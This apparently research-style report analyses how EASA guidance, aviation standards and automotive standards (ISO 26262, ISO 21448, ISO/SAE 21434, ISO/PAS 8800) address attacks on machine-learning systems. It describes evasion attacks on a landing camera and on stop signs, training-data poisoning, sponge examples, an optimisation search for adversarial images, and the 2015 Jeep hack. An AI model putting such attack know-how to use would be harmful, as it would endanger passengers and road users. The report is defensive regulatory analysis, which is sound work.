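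In IS-01 to IS-03, EASA names attacks on learned models, asks developers to analyse them and refers to methods for countering them, but does not specify what evidence is sufficient. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to the rules for the product concerned, and those rules contain no figure for how often a model may fail under attack.

### The link to DO-326A

For aircraft systems, EASA applies AMC 20-42, through which it recognises DO-326A and DO-356A. It wants applicants to adapt AMC 20-42 to the specific features of machine learning. The manufacturer of the landing system would carry out the usual security risk assessment, add protection where necessary and use analysis, reviews and security-oriented robustness testing to check that the protection works.

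It is unclear whether this approach covers the coloured sheets. AMC 20-42 deals with intentional unauthorised electronic interaction, and DO-326A excludes physical attacks from that term. Sending a manipulated picture over the aircraft's network is clearly electronic interaction, but laying sheets in a field is not, unless light from the sheets reaching a camera counts. EASA's description of evasion doesn't resolve this. A manufacturer could argue that the sheets are out of scope, but EASA could reply that adapting the process to machine learning would achieve little if it left out one of the best-known ways of fooling a camera.

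EASA adjusts how strictly objectives IS-01 to IS-03 apply when security measures have a SAL, a level on the scale that DO-356A uses for confidence in them. Its table has columns for SAL 3, SAL 2 and SAL 1 and allows three degrees of strictness. At the highest degree, the manufacturer must satisfy an objective with independence, which normally means that someone other than the developer checks the work. At the middle degree, it must satisfy the objective, but independence is not required. At the lowest, it negotiates with the authority over whether and how to satisfy the objective.

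Since only security measures have a SAL, the manufacturer has to decide what counts as a security measure. An authenticated connection between camera and computer clearly counts. It is less clear whether training the model on manipulated pictures is a security measure, with its own SAL, or just part of developing a good model.

### Adversarial test cases

The most concrete method against evasion is part of what EASA calls learning assurance, rather than the security objectives. Nobody can trace a requirement to a line of code in a learned model, so under learning assurance developers instead provide evidence about the data, the training and the trained model's performance.

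Objective LM-13 is to verify that the trained model is robust in adverse conditions, which for the landing system include snow and fog. EASA adds test cases outside the conditions the model was designed for, and "adversarial" cases, which do not come from the requirements but may still disrupt the model. Such testing resembles refutation testing under DO-356A.

EASA suggests that an optimisation program could play the attacker. In many neural networks, each neuron calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, z). If z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly, with the help of a variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

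y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ U × a,  y ≤ z − L × (1 − a)

The inequalities force y to equal z when a = 1 and to equal 0 when a = 0. A solver can combine these conditions for all neurons with a limit on how much each pixel of a runway picture may change, then search for the change that moves the model's answer furthest. If it finds a damaging picture, the developer can add it to the training data and retrain the model. A completed search that finds none proves that no such picture exists within the limit.

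EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they currently allow only local evaluations. A proof for one runway picture covers only that picture and others very close to it, while the camera on an approaching aircraft takes a new picture every fraction of a second. The sheets in the field, like the printed overalls in the factory, would probably change a few pixels by more than the proof allows.

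EASA suggests adversarial tests for the trained model under objective LM-13. Engineers then usually convert the model to run on the aircraft's own processor. For the converted model, EASA suggests tests under objective IMP-10 that include bad weather and unfamiliar inputs but no adversarial cases. Under another objective, EASA asks engineers to check that the conversion has preserved the model's properties, but this check covers resistance to attack only if they have listed it as one of those properties.

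The gap is wider for a model that a manufacturer buys already converted and verified on its target processor. IMP-10 applies to such a model but LM-13 does not, so the model could reach an aircraft without any adversarial test unless the security work under IS-03 includes one.

Good average performance cannot fill these gaps. In EASA's suggested procedure for the safety assessment, engineers estimate the model's error in service from its error on known data and a margin for data it has not seen. If g is the margin and δ a small probability, the result has this form:

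E(service) < E(known data) + g, with probability greater than 1 − δ

EASA points out that these errors are averages. Like the miss rate of the robot camera, they apply only to the kind of pictures taken in normal operation. But an attacker who finds one arrangement of sheets that fools the model can leave the sheets in place for every aircraft that lands.

### Poisoned data and borrowed models

Poisoning normally happens in a company's offices or at a supplier, long before anyone installs the model. EASA addresses such attacks mainly through provision ORG-02, which covers organisations rather than products. Under this provision, organisations should continuously assess the information security risks of designing, producing and operating learned models. EASA wrote it to prepare them for the Part-IS rules, which now apply.

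EASA lists unauthorised changes to the training, validation and test data among the threats to consider. Including the test data is important. Suppose a contractor marks the runway 20 metres too far left in the training pictures whenever a certain type of hangar is in view. Test pictures with correct labels should reveal the error, but the model will pass if the same contractor mislabels those in the same way. The word "unauthorised" fits this case poorly, since the contractor had permission to write the labels. IS-01 covers it better because it refers to any attacker who alters data.

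ORG-02 also covers denial of service. EASA mentions sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a model compute for as long as possible. In the landing system, a correct answer that arrives several seconds late could still mislead the pilots.

Learning assurance objective LM-11 asks for an analysis of how sensitive the training process is to fluctuations in the data, including wrong labels. A developer who tests this only with random mistakes will learn little about deliberate poisoning. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the errors may largely cancel out, but if all of the wrong labels are on pictures that show the same hangar, the model can learn to mislabel pictures with that hangar.

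Companies may also start from a model that someone else has trained. Under objective RU-01, they should first assess the consequences, and EASA lists what to consider, including the model's intended behaviour, operating conditions, performance, documentation and licensing restrictions. The list omits possible tampering with the model, which is odd for the objective that deals specifically with models trained by others, though a manufacturer that follows IS-01 properly should still consider it.

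### What EASA admits and what it excludes

EASA says that no commonly recognised protection measures have proved effective in all cases. The protection of a learned model may so degrade faster than that of ordinary aviation technology. EASA therefore asks for systems that are resilient and that fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks.

This advice is sensible but fits poorly with certification, which gives manufacturers an incentive to change as little as possible. A company can often correct a faulty signature check with a small software update, but to protect the landing system against a newly published attack, it may have to collect more pictures, retrain the model and repeat much of the verification.

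EASA does not currently accept learned models in aircraft software or hardware at DAL A or B, the levels for failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. It also excludes them from the upper levels for air traffic systems. EASA cites a lack of experience and of means of compliance for the most demanding objectives, and intends to revisit the limit.

The exclusion probably does more to contain attacks than any of the security objectives, although it was not designed for that purpose. It is weaker against an attacker who combines effects, as with the forged take-off weight and the falsified display, because a DAL reflects the effects of a fault. For example, pilots would notice a wrong centreline in clear weather, but it could be hazardous in poor visibility if someone also falsifies another source of guidance, even though the model is only at DAL C.

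EASA also states that safety risk mitigation, such as a monitor that checks the model's output and switches to a conventional system, cannot make up for gaps in meeting the safety assessment, information security or ethics objectives. It does accept such mitigation when manufacturers cannot meet all the objectives on learning assurance and on explaining the model's behaviour.

The rule makes sense, because a monitor that catches ordinary errors may fail against someone who knows how it works. A manufacturer could still compare the camera's centreline with radio guidance from the airport and present this comparison as a security control under IS-02, provided that it also tests whether an attacker could falsify both. Surprisingly, a manufacturer may use a backup to compensate for incomplete work on adversarial test cases, because these belong to learning assurance, but it may not do so for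 IS-01 to IS-03.

### From the Concept Paper to rules

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. According to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency is basing the work on Issue 02 and plans to write a general framework before changing the rules for each part of aviation. The framework must also satisfy the EU AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems include cybersecurity.

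The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. Public descriptions of it discuss robustness in general at length but contain very little about attackers. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the framework addresses areas including technical robustness, explainability, safety risk mitigation, human oversight and expertise. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, gives the closest account of individual clauses and describes a risk assessment that combines a hazard's severity with its likelihood per hour of operation. Neither account mentions evasion or poisoning, so it is uncertain how much of IS-01 to IS-03 EASA has carried over.

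Nobody can assign such a likelihood to an attack, so the proposal would need a separate way to refer attacks to the security risk assessment in AMC 20-42.

Two of the proposed limits would help against attackers. Halldale quotes EASA as saying that safety-related systems may not keep learning while in operation. This would prevent attacks like the one in which Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, although someone could still poison the data for a later update. According to 120magl, the proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If that is the whole exclusion, it is looser than the one in Issue 02, which also excluded learned models from functions whose failure could be hazardous.

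The consultation closed in February 2026. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that EASA planned a second proposal for the same year, to apply the general framework to the regulations for each domain. EASA would have to use that proposal to connect the framework to the existing security rules. The proposal was not yet on the list of recent work that EASA (2026) gave for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

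The terms of reference provide for changes to Part-IS. In them, EASA names Regulation 2023/203, which covers airlines and maintenance companies among others, but not Regulation 2022/1645, which covers the design and production organisations that are likely to hold most training data. EASA may have meant both, since "Part-IS" commonly refers to the two together. If it did not, the amended rules would not cover the companies best placed to prevent poisoning.

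EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, in which a human may supervise from a distance or be absent. The absence of a human matters for evasion attacks because, at present, a pilot looking out of the window is a good defence against a false centreline.

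Issue 03 keeps security in the framework. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, explains that applicants must always complete the full trustworthiness analysis, including the security assessment, while the depth of the other work varies with the level of automation and the criticality. This is firmer than leaving security work to negotiation, but it does not specify which attacks the assessment must include or how an applicant proves that a defence works.

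The post also describes a new idea called net safety benefit. If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its manufacturer may be able to reduce the required assurance level by one step, within limits. A landing system that prevents accidents in ordinary bad weather might qualify. A fair calculation of the net benefit would have to include attacks, because the same system could give attackers a new way to cause accidents.

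EASA's conference paper suggests that attacks on machine learning are not prominent in the agency's current thinking, though it is only a rough guide. Information security is not among the paper's four themes of trustworthy AI. Its questions for regulators to ask include how applicants have selected, labelled and protected their data sets, and how they detect cyber threats after deployment. Neither of these would lead a regulator to ask whether anyone has tried to fool the model before it enters service.

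### ED-324 and the missing security guidance

The standard that the Aerospace Industries Association criticised is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, describes its contents. The first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Manufacturers may use it up to DAL C on aircraft and the corresponding levels in air traffic systems. Information security is explicitly out of scope.

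In 2021 the committees published AIR6988, a statement of concerns about existing standards. SAE International and EUROCAE summarise the main problem as people's inability to directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details to functional needs. The solution in ED-324 is to control the development process and measure the model's performance against thresholds. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That definition may work for ordinary errors, but under it the landing system's model would count as safe if it found the runway in nearly all normal pictures, even if someone could fool it with a few sheets.

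There is a reasonable argument for leaving security out of ED-324 and relying on DO-326A instead, as DO-178C does. This would fit with what SAE International and EUROCAE say they want to do, to close a gap without disturbing the standards that already work at system level.

This division of labour is harder to maintain for learned models. In conventional software, a security engineer can ask for a signature check, and a programmer can write one and trace it to the requirement. But if the security engineer asks for a model that resists altered pictures, the developers have to change how they collect data, train the model and test it, which are the activities that ED-324 governs. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly argued that learning assurance should include safeguarding the training data. ED-324 would have to specify where security work belongs in a model's development, though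 it needn't contain a whole security process.

The committees have started to deal with this separately. WG-114 approved a subgroup on information security in July 2025, which planned to begin with an analysis of the gaps and to consult regulators and other standards committees. EUROCAE now lists a report on the subject among the group's unfinished documents. As of late October 2026, the schedule was as follows:

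| Unfinished document | EUROCAE's target date |
|---|---|
| ED-324, development and assurance of systems with machine learning | 31 December 2026 |
| Report on information security concerns | 31 December 2026 |
| ER-43, report on human factors concerns | 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Report on reinforcement learning and gaps in ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |
| Report on use cases for ED-324 | 30 June 2027 |

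The dates may slip again. In August 2025 the committees still expected to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but they had about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot to work through.

Even if both documents appear on time, they will only partly address the 2024 criticism. The subcommittee asked for protection in the first issue of the standard, and ED-324 will not contain it. The planned report is titled as an assessment of concerns, which suggests that it will describe the problem more than provide guidance for manufacturers. More may follow, since the subgroup's stated aim includes guidance for developing AI that addresses these concerns.

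EASA's Concept Paper addresses more of the criticism. It covers poisoning and evasion, and it extends the principles of AMC 20-42 to areas without their own security guidance, such as ground systems. But it is not a certification standard, and a manufacturer can't show compliance with it as it can with DO-326A. The subcommittee's prediction that certification might be impossible still looks too pessimistic for Europe, since EASA can agree the details with each applicant. This is slower and less predictable than following a standard, and two applicants with similar cameras could provide different evidence.

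### The FAA's position

In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association said that the FAA's draft roadmap for AI had much in common with EASA's but did not specifically address cybersecurity. The FAA may have added to the draft since. It wanted to begin with low-risk applications and expected designers to protect the aircraft against failures of the learned component, such as improper learning. The agency is also in contact with the standards committees, whose new security subgroup planned to consult it.

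Without specific guidance, an American manufacturer would have to rely on the special conditions for aircraft security, or on the general rule the FAA has proposed to replace them. If poisoning alters the model the manufacturer installs, it could count as one of the malicious changes that the special conditions require manufacturers to prevent, even though the attacker never touches the aircraft. The sheets in the field are harder to bring under the special conditions, because they change nothing on board and the camera is supposed to look at the ground.

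## How the automotive safety and cybersecurity standards refer to one another

For road vehicles, ISO divides the work by cause of harm. Model Engineering Solutions' *Differences and synergies between functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity* explains that ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers insufficient functions, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers unauthorised actions. Each standard has a few clauses that refer to the others. These clauses take the place of a bridging document, as road vehicles have no counterpart to IEC TR 63069 or DO-326A. PAS 11281, a British code of practice outside the ISO series, also covers how security affects vehicle safety. A timeline by NCC Group (2025) dates it to December 2018.

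### The attack on the Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They got into the car's entertainment system over the mobile phone network, reprogrammed a chip that linked that system to the CAN bus, and sent messages that other control units accepted as genuine. They could cut the drive to the wheels at speed and disable the brakes when the car was moving slowly. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

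*The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems* (Piątek, 2025) attributes the attack to risks that nobody had properly identified and to insufficient isolation between the car's electronic systems. The attack did not require anything in the car to break down first, and the danger came from the radio's connections to other systems. Safety engineers had little reason to study the entertainment system, because a radio that fails is unlikely to hurt anyone.

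SAE published J3061, a guidebook on vehicle cybersecurity, in January 2016. That year it began work with ISO on the replacement, ISO/SAE 21434.

### Communication channels in ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 was the first to mention security, and ISO (2018) lists "references to cyber-security" among its main changes. Part 2, on safety management, requires a company to maintain effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and other disciplines that contribute to functional safety. In the standard's example, the security team might use these channels to report a problem that could violate a safety goal, or the safety and security teams might use them to discuss competing requirements.

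Annex E, a two-page informative annex, suggests what the safety and security teams could exchange in each phase. During planning, they can align their schedules and milestones. In the concept phase, the safety team can pass on its hazards and their risks, which help the security team look for threats. The security team can report threats that could cause a hazard, so that the safety team can check whether its hazard analysis is complete. During development, each team can check whether its measures interfere with the other's. Once the car is in production, they can coordinate how they monitor vehicles on the road and respond to incidents.

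Suppose a car's power steering accepts commands from a parking assistant, but only below 10 km/h. In the concept phase, the safety engineers would tell the security engineers that a sudden steering movement at motorway speed could kill. The security engineers might reply that an intruder on the vehicle network could forge both the steering command and the speed signal that allows it. The safety engineers may have dismissed this combination as too unlikely, as with the forged take-off weight and the falsified cockpit display.

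ISO states in Part 2 that notes, examples and other informative content are only guidance, so a company can leave out all of this and still comply. It must have a channel but can decide what to send through it. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes the 2018 edition's treatment of security as limited to the interface from functional safety to cybersecurity. That limit was sensible at the time because there was no finished security standard to refer to. ISO has since marked Part 2 for revision.

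### Causes of hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 contains a table that assigns causes of hazardous events to standards. Its main entries are as follows:

| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| Failure of an electrical or electronic system | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiency, including that of an AI-based algorithm | ISO 21448 |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
| Vehicle surroundings, such as weather and other road users | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 |
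| Attack that exploits a vehicle security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |

ISO 21448 likewise excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope, as well as "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

The table helps a manager allocate work, but engineers often see an effect without knowing its cause, and they have to find the cause before they can use the table. If cars brake for no visible reason, the cause could be a software fault, a reflection that the radar wrongly detects as an obstacle, or a forged message.

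ISO 21448 also leaves attacks to the security standard, without specifying what information should be passed on. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 compile a list of triggering conditions, such as a reflection that causes the camera to detect a car where there is none. This list would be very useful to an attacker, so the security team should have it too. A stop sign altered with stickers is even harder to assign to one standard, because it deliberately exploits an algorithm's insufficiency, and ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies but not attacks. Two newer documents, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083, cover learned models and automated driving respectively.

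### Threat analysis and risk assessment in ISO/SAE 21434

The risk method in ISO/SAE 21434 is more closely tied to safety work, because it uses a scale from ISO 26262. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (2025) traces the method to EVITA, a research project that began publishing its approach in 2009. EVITA built on ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and influenced J3061.

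Engineers first identify the assets and the properties of each that need protection, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the steering example, one asset is the steering command, and its integrity matters most. They then describe damage scenarios, which are harmful consequences for road users. In this example, the damage scenario is that the car swerves at motorway speed and hits another vehicle.

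They rate the impact of each damage scenario in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. For safety, they must derive the rating from the severity classes in Part 3 of ISO 26262:

| Impact rating | Severity class | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | S3 | Fatal, or life-threatening with uncertain survival |
| Major | S2 | Severe or life-threatening, with probable survival |
| Moderate | S1 | Light or moderate |
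| Negligible | S0 | None |

The swerving car is rated S3 and is therefore severe. For this reason, Part 3 of ISO 26262 is the only normative reference in ISO/SAE 21434, meaning the only other document whose content becomes part of its requirements. The other categories extend the analysis beyond safety. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity* points out that companies may therefore have to use rigorous methods on products that could not injure anyone.

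Only severity carries over from the safety analysis to the security analysis, and rightly so, because the ASIL also depends on how often the driving situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. A fatal failure that no driver could control is ASIL D if the situation is common, but only ASIL A if it is very rare. An attacker can wait for the rare situation. Piątek cites experiments on driver assistance systems in which attacks timed to the driving context created danger in 83.4% of cases, almost always without prior warning. An attacker could also disable the brakes that the driver would use to control the situation. A safety team that hands over ASILs instead of severity classes would therefore mislead the security team.

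Next, engineers write threat scenarios, each describing a possible cause of the damage. In the example, someone forges the steering command, which destroys its integrity and makes the car swerve. The engineers then work out attack paths. One might lead from the mobile network into the entertainment system, then through the gateway between the vehicle's networks to the steering.

Such an attack path crosses several systems, but ISO (2021) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as written from the perspective of a single item, meaning the components that together provide one function, such as braking. The standard does not specify how a carmaker should distribute functions among items. In the Jeep, the attack entered through the radio, but the danger came from other items, such as the steering and brakes. Engineers who analyse only the radio may never list the damage scenario "the brakes fail", so the steering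 or brake team has to trace the path back to the radio.

For each path, engineers rate the attack feasibility, which means how easy the attack is. They can base the rating on the attack vector alone (whether the attacker needs physical access or can work remotely), on the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or on attack potential. Under the last of these, they add up points for what the attacker needs. An informative annex gives these values:

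| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

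A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *SISSA* (2024) reports that formula-based threat analysis methods are the most widely used, partly because people with little security experience can apply them. The result looks more exact than it is. An attack that takes five weeks instead of four gains 13 points, enough on its own to move it from high to medium feasibility.

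The rating can also go out of date quickly. Miller and Valasek were experts and had studied the Jeep at length, but they published much of their method a few weeks after the demonstration. Repeating the attack on an unrepaired car then took less time and knowledge. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore has a clause on continual activities, under which companies monitor new attacks and reassess their products.

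Engineers combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. A company can define its own matrix, and the standard gives this example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard allows its requirements on the security concept, product development and validation to be skipped for a threat scenario with a risk value of 1. In the example matrix, a potentially fatal attack never qualifies for this exemption, but an attack that causes severe, probably survivable injuries qualifies if its feasibility is very low. The exemption can therefore depend on a difference of a few points in the feasibility table.

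In the last step, the company decides how to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce the risk, share it (for example through a contract) or retain it. If the company reduces the risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, such as "the steering shall act only on genuine commands". If it shares or retains the risk, it records a cybersecurity claim, which can include its reasons for doing so.

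### What goes back to the safety design

The engineers turn the goal into security requirements and controls. They might add a code to each steering command so that the steering unit can check that the parking assistant sent it. The results then have to go back to the safety team, because the check takes time and can fail without any attack, for example if a workshop replaces the parking assistant and forgets to install the right key. The steering unit should then ignore the parking commands, but it must not switch off the power assistance that the driver needs to turn the wheel.

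A complete exchange between the two disciplines would look roughly like this:

| Stage | From safety to security | From security to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Hazards and severity classes | Threat scenarios, including combined effects |
| Goals | Safety goals | Cybersecurity goals, risks the company intends to retain |
| Design | Time limits and safe states | Controls, the delay they cause, their behaviour when a check fails |
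| Operation | Unexplained failures | Incidents, new vulnerabilities, planned updates |

Very little of this is compulsory. ISO/SAE 21434 requires engineers to use the severity classes, but they can look these up in a published standard without speaking to the safety team. A security engineer could therefore rate the swerving car S2 while safety engineers at the same company rate it S3. Hazards, threat scenarios, goals and conflicting requirements appear only in an example of what the disciplines might exchange.

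The decision to retain a risk needs the most care. If an attack could injure people, the safety case may depend on the assumption that someone has dealt with it. The safety team should therefore see every cybersecurity claim that concerns injury, ideally before the company accepts the claim.

### UN Regulation No. 155

UN Regulation No. 155 made cybersecurity a legal condition for selling cars. The UN forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted it in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. An authority first examines the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks during development, production and use. If the system is adequate, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer needs this certificate to apply for approval of a vehicle type, and must then show a risk assessment of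 that type, the measures it has taken and tests that prove they work. The European Union has required this for new types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

The regulation would have applied to the Jeep's main weakness. It requires the manufacturer to assess the vehicle's critical elements, their interactions and their connections to outside systems, which is a broader scope than the single item in ISO/SAE 21434. The manufacturer also has to manage risks from its suppliers and report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year.

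Regulation No. 155 does not require carmakers to follow ISO/SAE 21434, but Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry* reports that they usually implement the two together. ISO is preparing ISO/DTS 5112, a draft guide to auditing cybersecurity management systems whose processes follow ISO/SAE 21434. China has its own standard, GB 44495-2024, and the United States relies on guidelines.

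The regulation adds little to the connection between cybersecurity and safety. A footnote mentions ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 together as examples of standards that staff at approval authorities and their test laboratories should know. The regulation does not require a manufacturer to show that its safety and security teams have compared their results. This omission matters because many companies do little more than the law requires. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles* describes regulatory requirements as the industry's "minimum deliverable" and attributes the reluctance to do more to the lack of large-scale attacks so far.

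### Assurance levels and verification

Two further documents are meant to make ISO/SAE 21434 more specific. PAS 8475 covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) and targeted attack feasibility, and TR 8477 covers verification and validation.

Cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs), which already appear in an informative annex of ISO/SAE 21434, describe how rigorously engineers should carry out security work. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reports that the draft reduces them to three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced) and adjusts the activities, their depth, their formality and the independence of the people who check them.

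*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that engineers determine a CAL for each cybersecurity goal from the impact and the attack vector. The requirements they derive from the goal inherit its CAL, and they develop each component to the highest CAL among its requirements. Safety requirements inherit an ASIL in a similar way, but a component with a low ASIL can still need a high CAL. For example, a car radio may need no ASIL, yet it could receive requirements with the highest CAL if it lies on a remote attack path to the brakes.

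The ASIL and CAL scales do share some ideas. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, compares the rules on independent assessment. For an ASIL D item, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. Wooderson proposes the same rule for CAL 3. For CAL 2, the proposed rule matches the one for ASIL C: the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as the team.

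Targeted attack feasibility is the rating an attack should have after the controls are in place. If forging a steering command is currently rated high, a carmaker could ask its supplier for controls that lower the rating to very low. The CAL describes how carefully the supplier works, while the target describes how strong the protection has to be. Customers need both, because a supplier could develop a component very carefully and still leave it weakly protected. However, the target appears only in an informative annex of the draft, so a supplier could comply with PAS 8475 without a target.

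Wooderson criticises the verification and validation requirements in ISO/SAE 21434 as very high-level, and TR 8477 addresses this criticism. It will be purely informative and organised by test objectives, and it will refer to SAE J3322 for the test methods.

Both documents are late. In December 2025 Wooderson expected them in the first quarter of 2026, but a 2026 version of the presentation still showed both being prepared for a ballot. PAS 8475 has since reached the ballot draft, which DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) lists as a July 2026 edition. Once ISO and SAE publish the PAS, it will be valid for three years, and they can extend it once for another three.

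### A duty to talk, with little on what to say

The main weakness of the automotive cross-references is that they require the teams to communicate but seldom specify what information they must share. Under requirement RQ-05-05 of ISO/SAE 21434, a company must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and maintain communication channels with them to coordinate the exchange of relevant information. Functional safety is mentioned in a note below the requirement, but not in the requirement itself. The work product, which is the document the company must produce as evidence, is a set of policies, rules and processes. An auditor could accept a rule that the teams meet every month without asking whether the security team has ever received the list of hazards.

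The best evidence of what happens in practice comes from Fraunhofer AISEC's interviews with security experts at six carmakers. Four of the companies had some strategy for managing security risks across divisions, but often applied it inconsistently. Divisions used different terms and incompatible risk scales, and rarely shared their damage scenarios. The study compared vehicle engineering, production and the servers that communicate with cars, so it did not directly measure contact between safety and security teams, but it is still relevant because the same kind of open-ended requirement governs that contact. If engineering divisions rarely share their descriptions of harm to road users, a duty to maintain channels is evidently not enough to make people use them.

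In a thesis that draws on more than ten years in the industry and a review of over 150 publications, Piątek writes that companies still mostly treat safety and cybersecurity separately, which leaves gaps in the analysis. Piątek proposes a joint development process as a remedy and tried it on a demonstration model of a motorway driving function. It remains to be seen how well the process would work in a car project with several suppliers and a deadline.

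According to *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), Bramberger and colleagues found that the automotive sector lacks standards with a structured process for engineering safety and security together, so companies have to coordinate several standards themselves. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher write in *Impact of security on safety* that vehicle standards address security but don't integrate it with safety. Their examples are ISO 26262 and the British PAS 1885, so their criticism may be less accurate now that ISO/SAE 21434 exists.

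Open-ended rules also favour the stronger team. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes safety teams as often well established and relatively large, and security teams as small, short of qualified people and often based elsewhere. Help Net Security adds that carmakers sometimes choose safety over security when they have to trade one off against the other. That may be right in a particular case, such as when a login would delay an emergency function. But neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/SAE 21434 contains a procedure for deciding, and without one a small security team will find it hard to object.

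The argument for this approach is that companies in the supply chain differ too much for detailed rules. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to the carmaker, the supplier of a steering unit, the company that writes the unit's software and the manufacturer of the chip inside it. A chip maker may develop a microcontroller before it has any customer, based on assumptions about how the chip will be used. It has no hazard analysis of a vehicle to consult, and requiring it to exchange one would produce only empty forms. Wooderson says CALs are hard to define for the same reason. Formal methods for hardware make no sense at the level of a whole vehicle, for example, and some ways of deriving test cases only suit software.

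This is a good argument against prescribing the same exchange for everyone. It is a much weaker argument against requiring an exchange from the carmaker, which has both a hazard analysis and a threat analysis of the same vehicle and could easily compare them. Wooderson suggests separate CAL profiles for each level of the supply chain, and the same idea would work for the exchange between safety and security. The carmaker's profile could require its safety and security teams to agree on severity classes, retained risks and how the car behaves when a security check fails. The chip maker's could list assumptions for its customers to verify.

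## What automotive machine learning guidance says about attacks

ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024), on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (April 2025), on automated driving, mainly address unintended errors. Either could have made clear who must deal with a stop sign that someone has altered with stickers.

### The scope of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, which means it contains requirements but is provisional. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in production vehicles other than mopeds, and focuses on machine learning. ISO sells the full text and offers a free preview containing the introduction and table of contents. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) reproduces many of the requirements.

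The scope clause lists three sources of risk: "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". In a camera that reads road signs, a random hardware error could be a faulty memory cell that changes one of the model's numbers. A systematic error could be a bug in the program that runs the model. An output insufficiency is a wrong answer from a model that runs exactly as trained, for example when it misreads a sign in fog.

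This list does not include attacks, but a model that misreads a sign with stickers on it is also running as trained and giving a wrong answer, so a company could fairly call the misreading an output insufficiency. The scope clause does not prevent this because, unlike the one in ISO 21448, it does not exclude cybersecurity.

ISO describes ISO/PAS 8800 as an extension of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and of ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Its introduction has a table of five related publications on AI safety, which does not include the security standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The table covers only AI safety, so later clauses could still refer to ISO/SAE 21434, but ISO evidently did not design ISO/PAS 8800 to connect to it.

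Hazard analysis is also outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers do it for the whole vehicle under other standards and give the resulting safety requirements to the AI developers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, because this has not been done for level 3 vehicles (those that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over). The criticism applies even more to attacks, because nobody has an acceptable error rate for them.

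### The AI safety life cycle applied to stop signs

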